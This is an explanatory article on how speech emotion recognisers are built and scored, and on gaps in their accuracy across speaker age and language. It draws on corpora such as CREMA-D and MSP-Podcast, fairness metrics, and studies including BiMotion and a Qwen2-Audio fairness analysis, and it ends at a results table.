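# Age and language gaps in speech emotion recognition: what evaluations have found

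## What does a speech emotion recogniser do, and how is a gap between groups measured?

Speech emotion recognition (SER) is the automatic estimation of a speaker's emotion from recorded speech. A recogniser takes an audio clip and returns either a word such as "angry" or ratings on a few scales. Researchers train recognisers on corpora, which are collections of recordings labelled by emotion, and test them on other labelled recordings. When they compare test scores between speakers of different ages or languages, they often find a gap. Part of the gap may come from the recogniser and part from the score itself, because several common scores depend on the mix of emotions in the test clips, even when the recogniser is equally good for every speaker.

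*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (Li, 2026) lists voice assistants, health monitoring and customer service among the technology's uses, and call centres use it to monitor calls. A misread emotion can do little harm, as when an assistant apologises to someone who was only bored. It can also be serious. If a care home relies on a voice monitor that classifies a sad resident as calm, staff may not check on her. When such errors fall mainly on one group, the result is what *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, calls a service disparity, meaning that a product works so much worse for some people that it burdens them or in effect denies them the service.

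In Recital 44 of the AI Act, EU legislators cite "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and they list limited reliability among the shortcomings. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and an amending regulation of July 2026 left its wording unchanged, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Other uses count as high-risk and are allowed under conditions, so a call centre may score its customers' moods but not its own agents'. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the detailed duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Since 2 August 2026, however, anyone who deploys emotion recognition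 has had to inform the people exposed to it, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*. Some respondents to a Commission consultation wanted a wider ban, for example in migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for one in its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), though it flagged the area for further consideration.

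### From waveform to label

When a caller says "I've been waiting since Monday" in a flat, low voice, the computer stores the sound as a waveform, a list of numbers that record the air pressure at the microphone thousands of times per second.

Engineers used to choose by hand what to compute from that list. Li groups these handcrafted features by what they describe: the pitch, energy and timing of the speech, the frequencies that the vocal tract lets through, and the quality of the voice. Voice quality includes jitter and shimmer, small irregularities in the frequency and loudness of the vocal cords' vibration. Many current recognisers start instead from a pretrained speech model, a network already trained on large amounts of speech without emotion labels. *Efficient Finetuning for Dimensional Speech Emotion Recognition in the Age of Transformers* (2025) describes the parts of one common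 choice, wav2vec 2.0. A convolutional encoder turns each short slice of the waveform into a vector (a row of numbers). A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, then adjusts each vector using the others, so that a vector from the word "Monday" also carries information about the words and melody before it. During pretraining, the network has to fill in stretches of sound that its trainers have masked, which requires no human labels.

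The last part of the recogniser, which is small, predicts the emotion. *Usefulness of Emotional Prosody in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) describes a typical version, in which one layer averages the vectors over the whole clip, a hidden layer follows, and an output layer returns three numbers, one for each emotion scale. A recogniser for emotion categories instead has one output per emotion and converts the outputs into probabilities. For the caller, it might return 50% neutral, 35% sad and 15% angry, so the label is "neutral". Developers fine-tune the recogniser, which means training it further on a smaller set of labelled clips. This sets the numbers inside the last layers and usually adjusts the pretrained network too. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) lists MSP-Podcast, IEMOCAP and EmoDB among the corpora that developers have used for this. The first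 two are in English and the third is in German.

A large pretrained model picks up words as well as tone. The words help most in judging how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, which is easier to tell from what people say than from how they sound. According to *Wav2Small* (2024), versions of wav2vec 2.0 with 12 or more transformer layers reach an agreement score of at least 0.64 for pleasantness on MSP-Podcast, against 0.416 for a version with six layers. A model that relies partly on English words should have less information to use when the speaker is speaking Thai.

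A speech language model instead accepts audio and answers in text, and it can label emotions zero-shot, without training on labelled examples of the task. *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition* (D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three parts. An audio encoder turns the clip into a sequence of vectors. A connector shortens the sequence and converts it into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes these vectors with a written prompt listing the allowed emotions and produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.

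The model replies in free text, so evaluators need a rule for matching replies to labels. If the model writes "saddened" where the corpus has "sad", D'Asaro and colleagues compare the spelling with each allowed label and take the closest one, provided it is close enough. That step alone raised Qwen2-Audio's macro-F1, a score defined below, from 74.93% to 76.56% on CREMA-D, an English corpus of 7,442 acted clips. Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *VoxEmo*, are stricter. They ask for exactly one label from a closed list, in a marked field at the end, and count a reply without a usable label as an error. They also tried five versions of the prompt, some of which first asked for a transcript or a description of the voice. Qwen2-Audio's results with the best and worst versions differed by more than 20 points on 11 of 35 corpora. An age gap of a few points measured with a single prompt therefore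 deserves some caution.

### Which label is the right one?

To score the recogniser's answer of "neutral" for the caller's clip, researchers need a correct label to compare it with. Most use emotion categories. The best-known set is the psychologist Paul Ekman's: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The number of categories varies between corpora, from 3 to 14 among the 35 that Zhang and colleagues use. Random guessing would therefore correctly identify about 33% of each emotion's clips in a corpus with 3 categories but about 7% in one with 14, so comparing raw scores between the two, perhaps to compare two languages, means little.

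The alternative is to rate the clip on scales. Arousal is how activated the speaker sounds, from calm to agitated; valence is how pleasant the emotion is; dominance is how much in control the speaker seems. Scales can separate emotions that share a category. Li gives the example of hot and cold anger, which are both unpleasant and high in dominance but differ in arousal.

The source of the emotion also matters. In acted speech, people perform an emotion on request, often with fixed sentences. Natural speech comes from material that was not made for the corpus, such as podcasts and television. Zhang and colleagues include 28 acted corpora and 7 natural ones, although one of the seven, MELD, consists of dialogue from the sitcom *Friends*, which is also performed by actors. An advantage of fixed sentences is that the words are the same for every emotion, so only the voice can distinguish one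 emotion from another.

Emotion is harder to recognise in natural speech than in acted speech. For a challenge at the speech conference Interspeech in 2025, Ferreira, Gris and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Emotion Recognition with Graph-Based Multimodal Fusion and Prosodic Features*, combined several audio models with features from the text and reached a macro-F1 of 39.79%. D'Asaro and colleagues quote a score of 76.60% for a fine-tuned version of the speech model Whisper on the acted clips of CREMA-D. The two tests also differ in other ways, so the difference in scores is only a rough guide to how much harder natural speech is.

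A recogniser's answer can be scored against an expressed label, which records the emotion the speaker was supposed to convey, or a perceived label, which records the emotion listeners heard. Acted corpora mostly have expressed labels, while natural corpora mostly have perceived labels because nobody told the speakers which emotion to convey. CREMA-D and IEMOCAP have both. If an actor asked for sadness performs it poorly and the recogniser returns "neutral", the answer is wrong by the expressed label but probably right by the perceived one.

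Listeners also disagree with each other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one of five listeners votes for neutral, two for angry and two for sad, and a "soft" label keeps the disagreement by storing the shares (0.2, 0.4 and 0.4). *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Chou, 2024) explains that the usual practice is to treat disagreement as noise and reduce the votes to one consensus label. Under a majority rule, a clip with a tied vote drops out of the test. Chou objects that this discards information about how people perceive emotion, and found on four English corpora that recognisers trained on all the ratings did better than those trained on consensus labels.

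To compare groups, a label must also mean the same thing in each group. Lin and colleagues state the condition that, given the same underlying emotion, the chance of each label should not depend on the speaker's group. If listeners tend to mistake older people's neutral voices for sad ones, this condition fails, and a recogniser loses points for correctly identifying those voices as neutral. The formulas below cannot detect this problem because they all use the label as the correct answer.

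### Scores for one group

Accuracy is the simplest score:

accuracy = clips with the correct label ÷ all clips

It favours common emotions. If 90% of the clips are neutral, a recogniser can ignore every other emotion and still score 90%. Unweighted average recall (UAR) removes this advantage. For each emotion *c*, researchers first compute the recall, and then they take the plain average over all K emotions:

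recall(c) = clips of emotion c with the label c ÷ all clips of emotion c

UAR = [recall(1) + recall(2) + … + recall(K)] ÷ K

Some papers, including *VoxEmo*, call UAR "unweighted accuracy" and ordinary accuracy "weighted accuracy", names that are easy to confuse. UAR counts an emotion with ten clips as much as one with a thousand, so in a small group a few errors can move the score by several points.

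Recall takes no account of false alarms. A recogniser that returns "sad" for everything has perfect recall for sadness. Precision covers the other side, and the F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

precision(c) = clips of emotion c with the label c ÷ all clips with the label c

F1(c) = 2 × precision(c) × recall(c) ÷ [precision(c) + recall(c)]

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each emotion. If the recogniser never predicts a particular emotion, precision for that emotion is undefined, and researchers normally set its F1 to zero.

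For ratings on scales the usual score is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) gives the formula, which in simplified notation is:

CCC = 2rst ÷ [s² + t² + (m − n)²]

Here r is the correlation between the recogniser's ratings and the human ones, s and t are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings, and m and n are their means. *EmoBed* (2019) explains that the result lies between −1 and 1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A constant error lowers the CCC but not the plain correlation. If a recogniser's ratings are always exactly one point below the human ones, and both sets have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. On MSP-Podcast, the wav2vec-type recogniser with three outputs scores 0.744 for arousal, 0.655 for dominance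 and 0.638 for valence.

### Gaps between groups

The obvious way to compare two groups is to compute one of these scores for each and subtract. Fairness researchers use more specific measures, and D'Asaro and colleagues apply three of them to SER. Each measure compares two groups, a and b, on a yes-or-no question such as "is this clip sad?". Let Y = 1 if the true label is sad and Ŷ = 1 if the recogniser's label is sad. Pr(… | a) is the probability within group a.

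Statistical parity gap = | Pr(Ŷ = 1 | a) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | b) |

Equal opportunity gap = | Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, a) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, b) |

Overall accuracy equality gap = | Pr(Ŷ = Y | a) − Pr(Ŷ = Y | b) |

Statistical parity, which Lin and colleagues call demographic parity, compares how often each group receives the label "sad", whether or not the label is correct. Equal opportunity compares how often the recogniser correctly labels sad speech, so it measures a difference in recall. Overall accuracy equality measures a difference in accuracy. A gap of zero is perfect fairness by that measure, but the three measures can give very different results. For age groups in CREMA-D, D'Asaro and colleagues' results for Qwen2-Audio range from 1.92 points on statistical parity to 15.62 on overall accuracy equality.

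Real tests have more than two groups and more than two emotions. With m groups there are m(m − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, and D'Asaro and colleagues compute the gap for each pair and average:

gap over all groups = [2 ÷ (m(m − 1))] × sum of the gaps over all pairs

For statistical parity and equal opportunity, they repeat this for each emotion against all the others ("sad or not", "angry or not"), then average again over the emotions. This step is unnecessary for overall accuracy equality because accuracy already covers every emotion.

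Averages of this kind can hide the gap that matters most. If accuracy is 80% for young speakers, 70% for middle-aged speakers and 60% for old speakers, the pairwise gaps are 10, 10 and 20 points. The reported average is 13.3 points, although the gap between young and old is 20. Averaging over emotions can reduce the figure further. If a recogniser detects older speakers' sadness 30 percentage points less often than younger speakers', but has no gap on the other five emotions, its average equal opportunity gap is 5 points.

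A difference in UAR can hide even more, because opposite differences in recall cancel out. If recall for older speakers is 20 points lower for anger and 20 points higher for sadness, both groups have the same UAR on a test of those two emotions. The average equal opportunity gap is 20 points, because it averages the sizes of the differences regardless of direction.

### How the mix of emotions can create an age gap

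Suppose a recogniser always answers "neutral". Of the younger speakers' clips, 80% are neutral and 20% are sad. Of the older speakers' clips, 60% are neutral and 40% are sad. Accuracy is therefore 80% for the younger speakers and 60% for the older ones, a 20-point gap that comes entirely from the mix of emotions. In both groups, the recogniser finds all the neutral clips and none of the sad ones, so UAR is (100 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50% for each.

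Compare a second, better recogniser that finds 90% of neutral clips and 60% of sad clips, again for young and old alike:

| | Always "neutral": younger | Always "neutral": older | Better recogniser: younger | Better recogniser: older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 84% | 78% |
| UAR | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 44.4% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Share of clips labelled "neutral" | 100% | 100% | 80% | 70% |

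Macro-F1 does not solve this problem. The useless recogniser still has a macro-F1 gap of about 7 points between the groups, because precision depends on how many of each group's clips are neutral. With the better recogniser, the older group scores slightly higher.

The fairness measures also give different results. The useless recogniser satisfies statistical parity and equal opportunity, but Lin and colleagues point out that any classifier that always gives the same answer passes both tests. It fails only overall accuracy equality, because the two groups' clips contain different mixes of emotions. The better recogniser also has an equal opportunity gap of zero, but its statistical parity gap is 10 points. It should have a gap, because the older group's clips contain more sadness. Making it label the same share of each group's clips as sad would mean missing more of the older group's sadness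 or wrongly labelling more of the younger group's clips as sad.

This is an example of a general conflict that Lin and colleagues describe. Equalised odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it also requires equal rates of false alarms. A recogniser cannot satisfy both equalised odds and statistical parity if the groups differ in how often the emotion occurs and its output carries any information about that emotion. To judge whether a recogniser works as well for older speakers as for younger ones, recall for each emotion in each group is more useful to report than statistical parity.

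CCC has a similar weakness. Suppose that human arousal ratings have a standard deviation of 1 among younger speakers and 0.5 among older ones, and that the recogniser's errors are random and have a standard deviation of 0.5 for both groups. The CCC is then 0.89 for the younger speakers and 0.67 for the older ones. It is lower for older speakers only because their ratings vary less, so errors of the same size are larger relative to that variation.

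## Whose voices are in the recordings?

Most of the emotional speech in research corpora is in English or Mandarin. The 35 corpora in *VoxEmo*, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, total about 714 hours in 15 languages. English-only corpora account for 403 of those hours, Mandarin-only corpora for 181, and two corpora that contain both languages for 47. The other 13 languages make up the remaining 83 hours, half of which are in Thai.

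### Hours and speakers by language

One English corpus, MSP-Podcast, accounts for 324 hours. Its makers cut podcasts into short utterances and had at least five crowd workers label each one, according to *EMO-SUPERB* (2024). The workers chose a main emotion from a list of eight, or "other", and could then pick from a longer list that includes frustration and disappointment.

BIIC-Podcast, in Taiwanese Mandarin, is the second largest corpus at 147 hours. According to *Is It Still Fair?* (2025), its makers followed a method similar to that used for the English corpus, which makes the two unusually good for comparing languages. With most other pairs of corpora, a gap in accuracy could just as well come from the microphones, the sentences or the acting as from the language. The releases used in that paper were almost the same size, at 166 hours of English and 157 of Mandarin, but the English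 corpus has since roughly doubled.

The Urdu corpus in *VoxEmo* is about 18 minutes long, less than a thousandth of the length of MSP-Podcast. *Cross-Corpus Multilingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2023) reports that the Urdu corpus consists of 400 clips from television talk shows, with 27 men and 11 women. Zhang and colleagues test on roughly a quarter of such a corpus at a time. For Urdu, that leaves about 25 clips for each of the four emotions if they are evenly spread, so one mistake changes that emotion's recall by four percentage points. One of the two Polish corpora is even shorter, with five actors and about 6 minutes of speech.

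The table below shows the two podcast corpora, some of the smallest corpora and those that matter most for comparing age groups. ElderReact and CSED are not in *VoxEmo*. ElderReact's length and number of speakers come from the dataset comparison in *MECO* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026). Entries that give only an age group, either 20 to 59 or 60 and over, follow *Cross-Lingual Cross-Age Group Adaptation for Low-Resource Elderly Speech Emotion Recognition* (Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues, 2023), which assigned whole corpora to one group or the other. A dash marks a missing figure.

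| Corpus | Language | Hours | Clips | Speakers | Ages | Speech; labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast | English | 324.1 | 212,801 | 3,711 | – | Natural; perceived |
| BIIC-Podcast | Taiwanese Mandarin | 147.2 | 69,874 | – | – | Natural; perceived |
| ESD | English, Mandarin | 29.1 | 35,000 | 20 | 20–59 (group) | Acted; expressed |
| IEMOCAP | English | 7.0 | 5,531 | 10 | 20–59 (group) | Acted; both |
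| CREMA-D | English | 5.3 | 7,442 | 91 | 20–74 | Acted; both |
| ElderReact | English | 2 | 1,323 | 46 | 60+ (group) | Natural; – |
| TESS | English | 1.6 | 2,800 | 2 | 26 and 64 | Acted; expressed |
| EmoDB | German | 0.6 | 816 | 10 | 21–35 | Acted; expressed |
| Urdu | Urdu | 0.3 | 400 | 38 | – | Natural; perceived |
| Polish | Polish | 0.1 | 450 | 5 | – | Acted; expressed |
| CSED | Mandarin | – | 652 | – | 60+ (group) | – |

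The hours for the corpora in *VoxEmo* cover only the clips that Zhang and colleagues kept. For example, they left out MSP-Podcast clips on which listeners disagreed, and they kept only four of IEMOCAP's emotions, which reduced that corpus from about 12 hours to 7.

*VoxEmo* includes no Arabic, which has about 450 million native speakers. Recorded Arabic is plentiful, but little of it is labelled for emotion. Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) gathered 31 Arabic speech datasets totalling roughly 6,200 hours, of which only two, with 7.3 hours between them, are emotion corpora. In both, the speakers read aloud in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, rather than in the dialects people speak with each other.

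Some researchers fill such gaps themselves. Cahyawijaya and colleagues recorded YueMotion, a small Cantonese corpus in which 11 adults each said ten everyday sentences in six emotions. It has 660 clips, about as many as CSED.

Total hours can also overstate how varied the recordings are. Half of the 28 acted corpora in *VoxEmo* have ten speakers or fewer. German has 12.8 hours, more than any of the 13 smaller languages except Thai, but one person recorded 12.2 of them for the PAVOQUE corpus. A recogniser trained on that corpus learns how one person performs anger in German. If it then does badly with other German speakers, its errors may have little to do with the language.

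Freely licensed corpora are spread more evenly across languages. *CAMEO* (Christop and Czajka, 2025) combines 13 of them in eight languages, and about a third of its 41,265 clips are in English. Bengali and Italian come next, with 7,000 and 6,902 clips, but 431 people recorded the Italian clips and only 20 recorded the Bengali ones.

### Which corpora come with speaker ages?

To measure an age gap, researchers need to know how old the speakers are. EmoDB and CREMA-D include each speaker's age, and *SEGAA* (2024) used this information to train models that predict age, gender and emotion. *Linguistic and Gender Variation in Speech Emotion Recognition using Spectral Features* (2021) gives an age range of 21 to 33 for RAVDESS, an acted English corpus with 24 speakers, and 23 to 30 for EMOVO, an acted Italian corpus with six. EmoDB's actors were aged 21 to 35, so EmoDB, RAVDESS and EMOVO can't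 show how well a recogniser works for older people.

Chen, Song and colleagues list the speakers' ages in IEMOCAP and ElderReact as unavailable. All the speakers in ElderReact are older people, so researchers can compare the corpus as a whole with a younger one, but without individual ages they cannot use it to find out whether accuracy is lower for speakers in their eighties than for those in their sixties.

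Nobody recruited the speakers in podcasts, so nobody asked their age. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, describe the same problem for emotion data from the web in general. Gender is easier to account for, and *Is It Still Fair?* selected almost equal numbers of men's and women's clips from MSP-Podcast. For age, *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* mentions only a "potential" lack of older speakers in that corpus. MSP-Podcast has 3,711 speakers and may well include more older people than all the acted corpora together, but without published ages researchers cannot directly test how well a recogniser works for them.

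A corpus collection may have a field for age but contain little age data. *CAMEO* has an age field for every clip. Christop and Czajka report that 94.5% of clips have a speaker identifier and 92.9% have a gender label, but they give no such figure for age.

CREMA-D is the best corpus in the table for comparing age groups because its younger and older actors perform the same 12 sentences. However, *SER_AMPEL* (Grossi and Gasparini, 2023) reports that only six of the 91 actors are 60 or over. Those six recorded 492 of the 7,442 clips.

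Cahyawijaya and colleagues included CREMA-D in BiMotion, their benchmark of English and Mandarin speech from two age groups. For training, they used 150 clips from the older actors and 5,000 from the others, a ratio of 1 to 33. The ratio in CREMA-D as a whole is about 1 to 14, but they kept 300 of the older actors' clips for testing. There are too few of these clips both to train a good recogniser and to test it reliably.

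The researchers split the older actors' clips into sets of 150, 42 and 300. Each of these actors recorded 82 clips on average, so the set sizes do not match whole numbers of actors, and at least one actor's clips are probably in more than one set. This is a drawback because a recogniser may do better on a voice it was trained on.

According to *Feature selection for emotion recognition in speech*, TESS has only two speakers, actresses aged 26 and 64, though its clips are more evenly split by age, with almost exactly as many from the older woman as from the younger. If a recogniser does worse with the 64-year-old, her age may be the reason, but so may her accent or the way she acts fear. More clips of the same two women would allow a more precise measurement of the difference but would not show whether age contributes to it. Researchers also cannot train on some older speakers and test on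 others. Zhang and colleagues split the TESS clips at random, as they do for other corpora with fewer than four speakers, so both voices are in the training set and the test set.

Despite this, the older actress recorded 699 (48%) of the 1,464 English training clips from older speakers in the BiMotion benchmark. Younger adults recorded 28,200 English training clips. In Mandarin, there are 200 clips from older speakers, all from CSED, and 15,000 from younger speakers, all from ESD. Only CREMA-D and TESS contain both age groups. In the rest of the benchmark, comparing age groups also means comparing corpora with different recording conditions and material.

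### What have reviews of emotion datasets found?

The largest review is by Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2021), in *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*. They examined 130 emotion datasets from 1996 to 2020, of which 55 were audio only and 27 combined sound with images. They found the participants' age range for only 49 datasets, and gender figures for 94. The average age range was about 20 to 45. Children under 12 and people aged 65 or over appeared in the fewest datasets, and the ranges did not widen noticeably over the years.

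The review probably overstates how well older people are represented. Because few datasets provided a full age distribution, Saakyan and colleagues counted a dataset towards every age group that overlapped with its age range. By this rule, CREMA-D covers people aged 65 or over, although at most six of its 91 actors can be that old. Who counts as older also depends on the age limit. The older actress in TESS, who is 64, is too young for this group but counts as older in BiMotion, where the limit is 60.

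Saakyan and colleagues also found that only nine datasets reported an age range for the people who labelled the data. This is a serious omission where the labels record the emotion that those people perceived. The review's language counts are consistent with the hours in *VoxEmo*. Of 60 languages reported for speech datasets, 42 were Indo-European and 11 were Mandarin or Chinese.

Grossi and Gasparini's review is smaller but deals only with speech. They found that most of the 46 datasets were acted, English and Chinese were the main languages, and older speakers were rare. They cite four datasets that include older speakers, among them CREMA-D and TESS. Only 12 of the 46 were available to other researchers.

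Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga studied 26 laboratory datasets with a total of 1,121 participants. Seven had no information on age. The mean age, where available, was between 20 and 30 in all but one dataset, probably because many research groups recruit their own students. But only two of the datasets consist of speech alone. The others contain mostly faces, body movements or signals such as heart rate, so the review is weaker evidence about voices than the other two.

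A well-known figure about age describes datasets of face images, not voices. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* states, in a passage on bias in SER, that only five of 92 large datasets included people aged 65 or over. The figure comes from *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (Park, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021), which examined 92 face-image datasets taken from an earlier study of facial recognition research. Park and colleagues did not examine speech, but they hoped that others would examine further kinds of data in the same way.

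The figure is less certain than it sounds, even for faces. Park and colleagues found some age information for only 24 of the 92 datasets, and in five of those the documented range included people over 65. The other 68 may also include older people. Grossi and Gasparini's review is the better source for a claim about speech.

### Do newer recordings of older people have emotion labels?

Several recent datasets contain many hours of older people's speech, but most of it is of no direct use for SER. *SeniorTalk* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 55.5 hours of natural conversation by 202 Mandarin speakers aged 75 to 85, about ten times the length of CREMA-D. Annotators marked each speaker's age, gender and origin, transcribed the words, rated accent strength and noted sounds such as laughter, but they did not label emotions. The same paper lists a much larger Mandarin dataset, AISHELL-ASR0060,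 in which 503 people aged 55 or over read aloud for 793 hours. This is more than twice the length of MSP-Podcast, but reading aloud is unlikely to produce much emotion.

*WildElder* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) contains 33.7 hours of speech by older Mandarin speakers, taken from online videos. It has no emotion labels either. Annotators transcribed the speech and labelled each speaker's gender, accent and age group, estimating the age group from clues such as the video's title and the speaker's appearance and voice. The speech is varied and natural enough that emotion labels would make the dataset valuable for SER, but errors in the estimated ages would make comparisons between, say, people in their seventies and eighties less reliable.

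*MECO* does have emotion labels, but unlike those in the other corpora, they record the emotions participants said they felt, rather than emotions they expressed or others perceived. Chen, Song and colleagues showed short films to 42 Chinese adults aged 57 to 85, 15 of whom had mild cognitive impairment. After each film, participants reported which emotion they had felt and rated its valence and arousal. The researchers recorded sound only during this two-minute self-assessment, when the feeling may already have faded. They tested recognisers on video, brain activity and heart signals, and left the audio for later work.

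Grossi and Gasparini's own dataset, SER_AMPEL, comes closer to what an age comparison needs. They recorded conversations with 81 older Italians (average age 73) and 10 younger adults, using questions and music to evoke emotions in both groups. When they described the dataset in 2023, they had not finished labelling and transcribing these conversations. The part ready for testing consisted of clips of 10 older voice actors from films and television series. It had 89 negative clips, 27 positive and 3 neutral, so recall for neutral speech could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

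## How accurately are older speakers' emotions recognised?

Recognisers have scored lower on older speakers than on younger ones in some tests and higher in others. The largest gap is 40 points, between younger and older Mandarin speakers, but the two groups came from different corpora. When researchers in France recorded both age groups doing the same tasks with the same equipment, their models did better on the older group.

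### Training on one age group and testing on another

BiMotion, a benchmark that Cahyawijaya and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to study age and language together. It divides both English and Mandarin speakers into two age groups, 20 to 59 and 60 or over. The researchers used XLSR-53, a version of wav2vec 2.0 pretrained on speech in 53 languages, including English and Mandarin. They fine-tuned it separately on training clips from each of the four groups and from several combinations of groups, then tested the resulting recognisers on the groups' test clips.

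Their score was weighted F1, an average in which each emotion counts in proportion to its number of clips:

weighted F1 = [n(1) × F1(1) + … + n(K) × F1(K)] ÷ [n(1) + … + n(K)]

Here n(c) is the number of test clips with emotion c. The weights make the score depend on the mix of emotions. If a recogniser has an F1 of 80% for neutral and 40% for fear in both age groups, a group with three neutral clips for every fearful one scores 70%, and a group with the opposite mix scores 50%.

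The columns of the table are the groups tested, and the scores are percentages. "Younger" means 20 to 59.

| Training data | Older, English | Younger, English | Older, Mandarin | Younger, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group only | 55.12 | 70.28 | 57.00 | 97.00 |
| Other age group, same language | 40.40 | 27.69 | 26.69 | 14.56 |
| Same age group, other language | 14.54 | 32.42 | 16.06 | 57.54 |
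| Other age group, other language | 27.48 | 9.71 | 24.75 | 28.71 |
| Same group + other age group, same language | 66.96 | 75.47 | 59.93 | 97.00 |
| Same group + same age group, other language | 54.55 | 74.13 | 54.84 | 95.82 |
| All four groups | 68.06 | 77.24 | 52.21 | 97.40 |

Models trained only on the group they are tested on score 15 points lower for older speakers than for younger ones in English, and 40 points lower in Mandarin. The Mandarin gap can't be attributed to age alone, because the younger group has 15,000 training clips, all from ESD, while the older group has 200, all from CSED. The 1,500 Mandarin test clips are also fewer than the average ESD speaker recorded, so the speakers in the ESD test set are probably in its training set too, which makes the task easier.

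The table suggests that ESD is easy for a recogniser trained on similar recordings. After training on younger English speakers, whose clips include the English half of ESD, the recogniser scored 57.54 on younger Mandarin speakers without training on any labelled Mandarin clips. That is slightly better than the score for older Mandarin speakers after training on their own clips.

The English gap is a little easier to interpret because CREMA-D and TESS contribute clips to both age groups. But the younger group has 19 times as many training clips. About 31% of the older group's test clips are natural speech from ElderReact, whereas all the younger group's clips are acted. Another 43% of the older group's test clips come from the older of TESS's two actresses. Her voice is also in the training set, which probably raises the older group's score. These differences affect the gap in opposite directions,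 and the researchers did not publish scores for each corpus that would show which matters most.

### Does a recogniser need to learn from older voices?

A recogniser trained only on younger English speakers scored 40.40 on older ones, about 15 points below one trained on older speakers, despite having much more training data. In Mandarin, a recogniser trained on 200 clips of older speakers scored 57.00 on this group, compared with 26.69 for one trained on 15,000 clips of younger speakers. Cahyawijaya and colleagues concluded that recognising emotion in different age groups and languages requires very distinct speech features.

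Differences between the corpora could produce the same pattern. Two pairs of groups share corpora: older and younger English speakers share CREMA-D and TESS, and younger English and younger Mandarin speakers share ESD. Recognisers trained on one group and tested on another scored 39.5 on average when the two groups shared a corpus and 20.3 when they did not. The difference remains among recognisers trained on younger adults, all of which had plenty of data, with averages of 43.5 and 26.3. A good part of the apparent failure to transfer between ages or languages may therefore come from differences in recording sessions, scripts and labelling methods.

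Adding data worked better than replacing it. Adding the younger English speakers' clips to the older speakers' own raised the older group's score from 55.12 to 66.96. The same recogniser scored 75.47 on younger English speakers, so the age gap in English fell from 15 points to 8.5. Adding the 200 clips of older Mandarin speakers instead made almost no difference to the score for older English speakers.

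Older Mandarin speakers gained less. Their score rose by 3 points when the researchers added the younger Mandarin clips to the training data, but fell by 5 when they trained on all four groups together. The older Mandarin clips were then only 200 of almost 45,000, and the researchers suggest that the rest of the data skewed the recogniser towards the other speakers. They also plotted the recogniser's internal representation of the clips in two dimensions. The younger speakers' clips filled in areas where the older speakers' test clips lay but their training clips did not. This plausibly explains why added data helps, though a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the representation.

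The written results do not always match the table. The researchers report that training on all four groups raised the score for younger English speakers by about 17 points, but the table shows a gain of 7. They also give an average of 57.34 for training on the same age group in both languages, but the four scores average 69.8. It is also unclear why adding 1,464 clips of older people to a training set of 28,200 clips would raise the score for younger English speakers by 5 points. The paper does not report how much scores vary between training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

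### Younger and older actors in CREMA-D

CREMA-D allows a comparison within a single corpus, though only one of its six older actors is a woman.

Gasparini and Grossi (2022), in *Sentiment recognition of Italian elderly through domain adaptation on cross-corpus speech dataset*, trained a recogniser on the 85 actors under 60 and tested it on the other six. The recogniser used 88 handcrafted features of each clip and a set of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. The researchers grouped anger, fear, sadness and disgust as "negative", relabelled happiness as "positive", and kept neutral as a third class.

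The recogniser was 70% accurate on the older actors, but about 68% of their clips are negative, so always answering "negative" would have been almost as accurate. Macro-F1 is more informative because always answering "negative" would have scored only about 27%, while the recogniser scored 62%. Its F1 was 79% for negative clips, 55% for neutral ones and 51% for positive ones. The researchers did not test the recogniser on younger actors it had not heard before, so the age gap cannot be calculated.

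Gasparini and Grossi tested whether adapting the recogniser to older voices would help. They adapted it using clips from five of the six older actors and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each actor. One method gave more weight to younger actors' clips that resembled the older actors' clips. The other trained a series of recognisers, each giving less weight to the younger actors' clips that the previous one had got wrong. Macro-F1 was 60% with the first method and 62% with the second, so neither improved on the original recogniser. If age greatly changed how each emotion sounds, one would expect the adaptation to help at least somewhat. However, Gasparini and Grossi caution that professional actors over 60 may sound more like younger adults than other older people do, and that six people are too few for a conclusion.

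#### An age gap in Qwen2-Audio

D'Asaro and colleagues measured gaps between groups when Qwen2-Audio, the speech language model, labelled CREMA-D clips without any training on them. They ran each test ten times. Of the three characteristics they examined, age had the largest gap in overall accuracy, but the smallest in recall:

| CREMA-D, gap in points | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
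| Overall accuracy equality | 15.62 | 10.18 | 8.19 |
| Equal opportunity (recall) | 5.01 | 7.80 | 6.54 |
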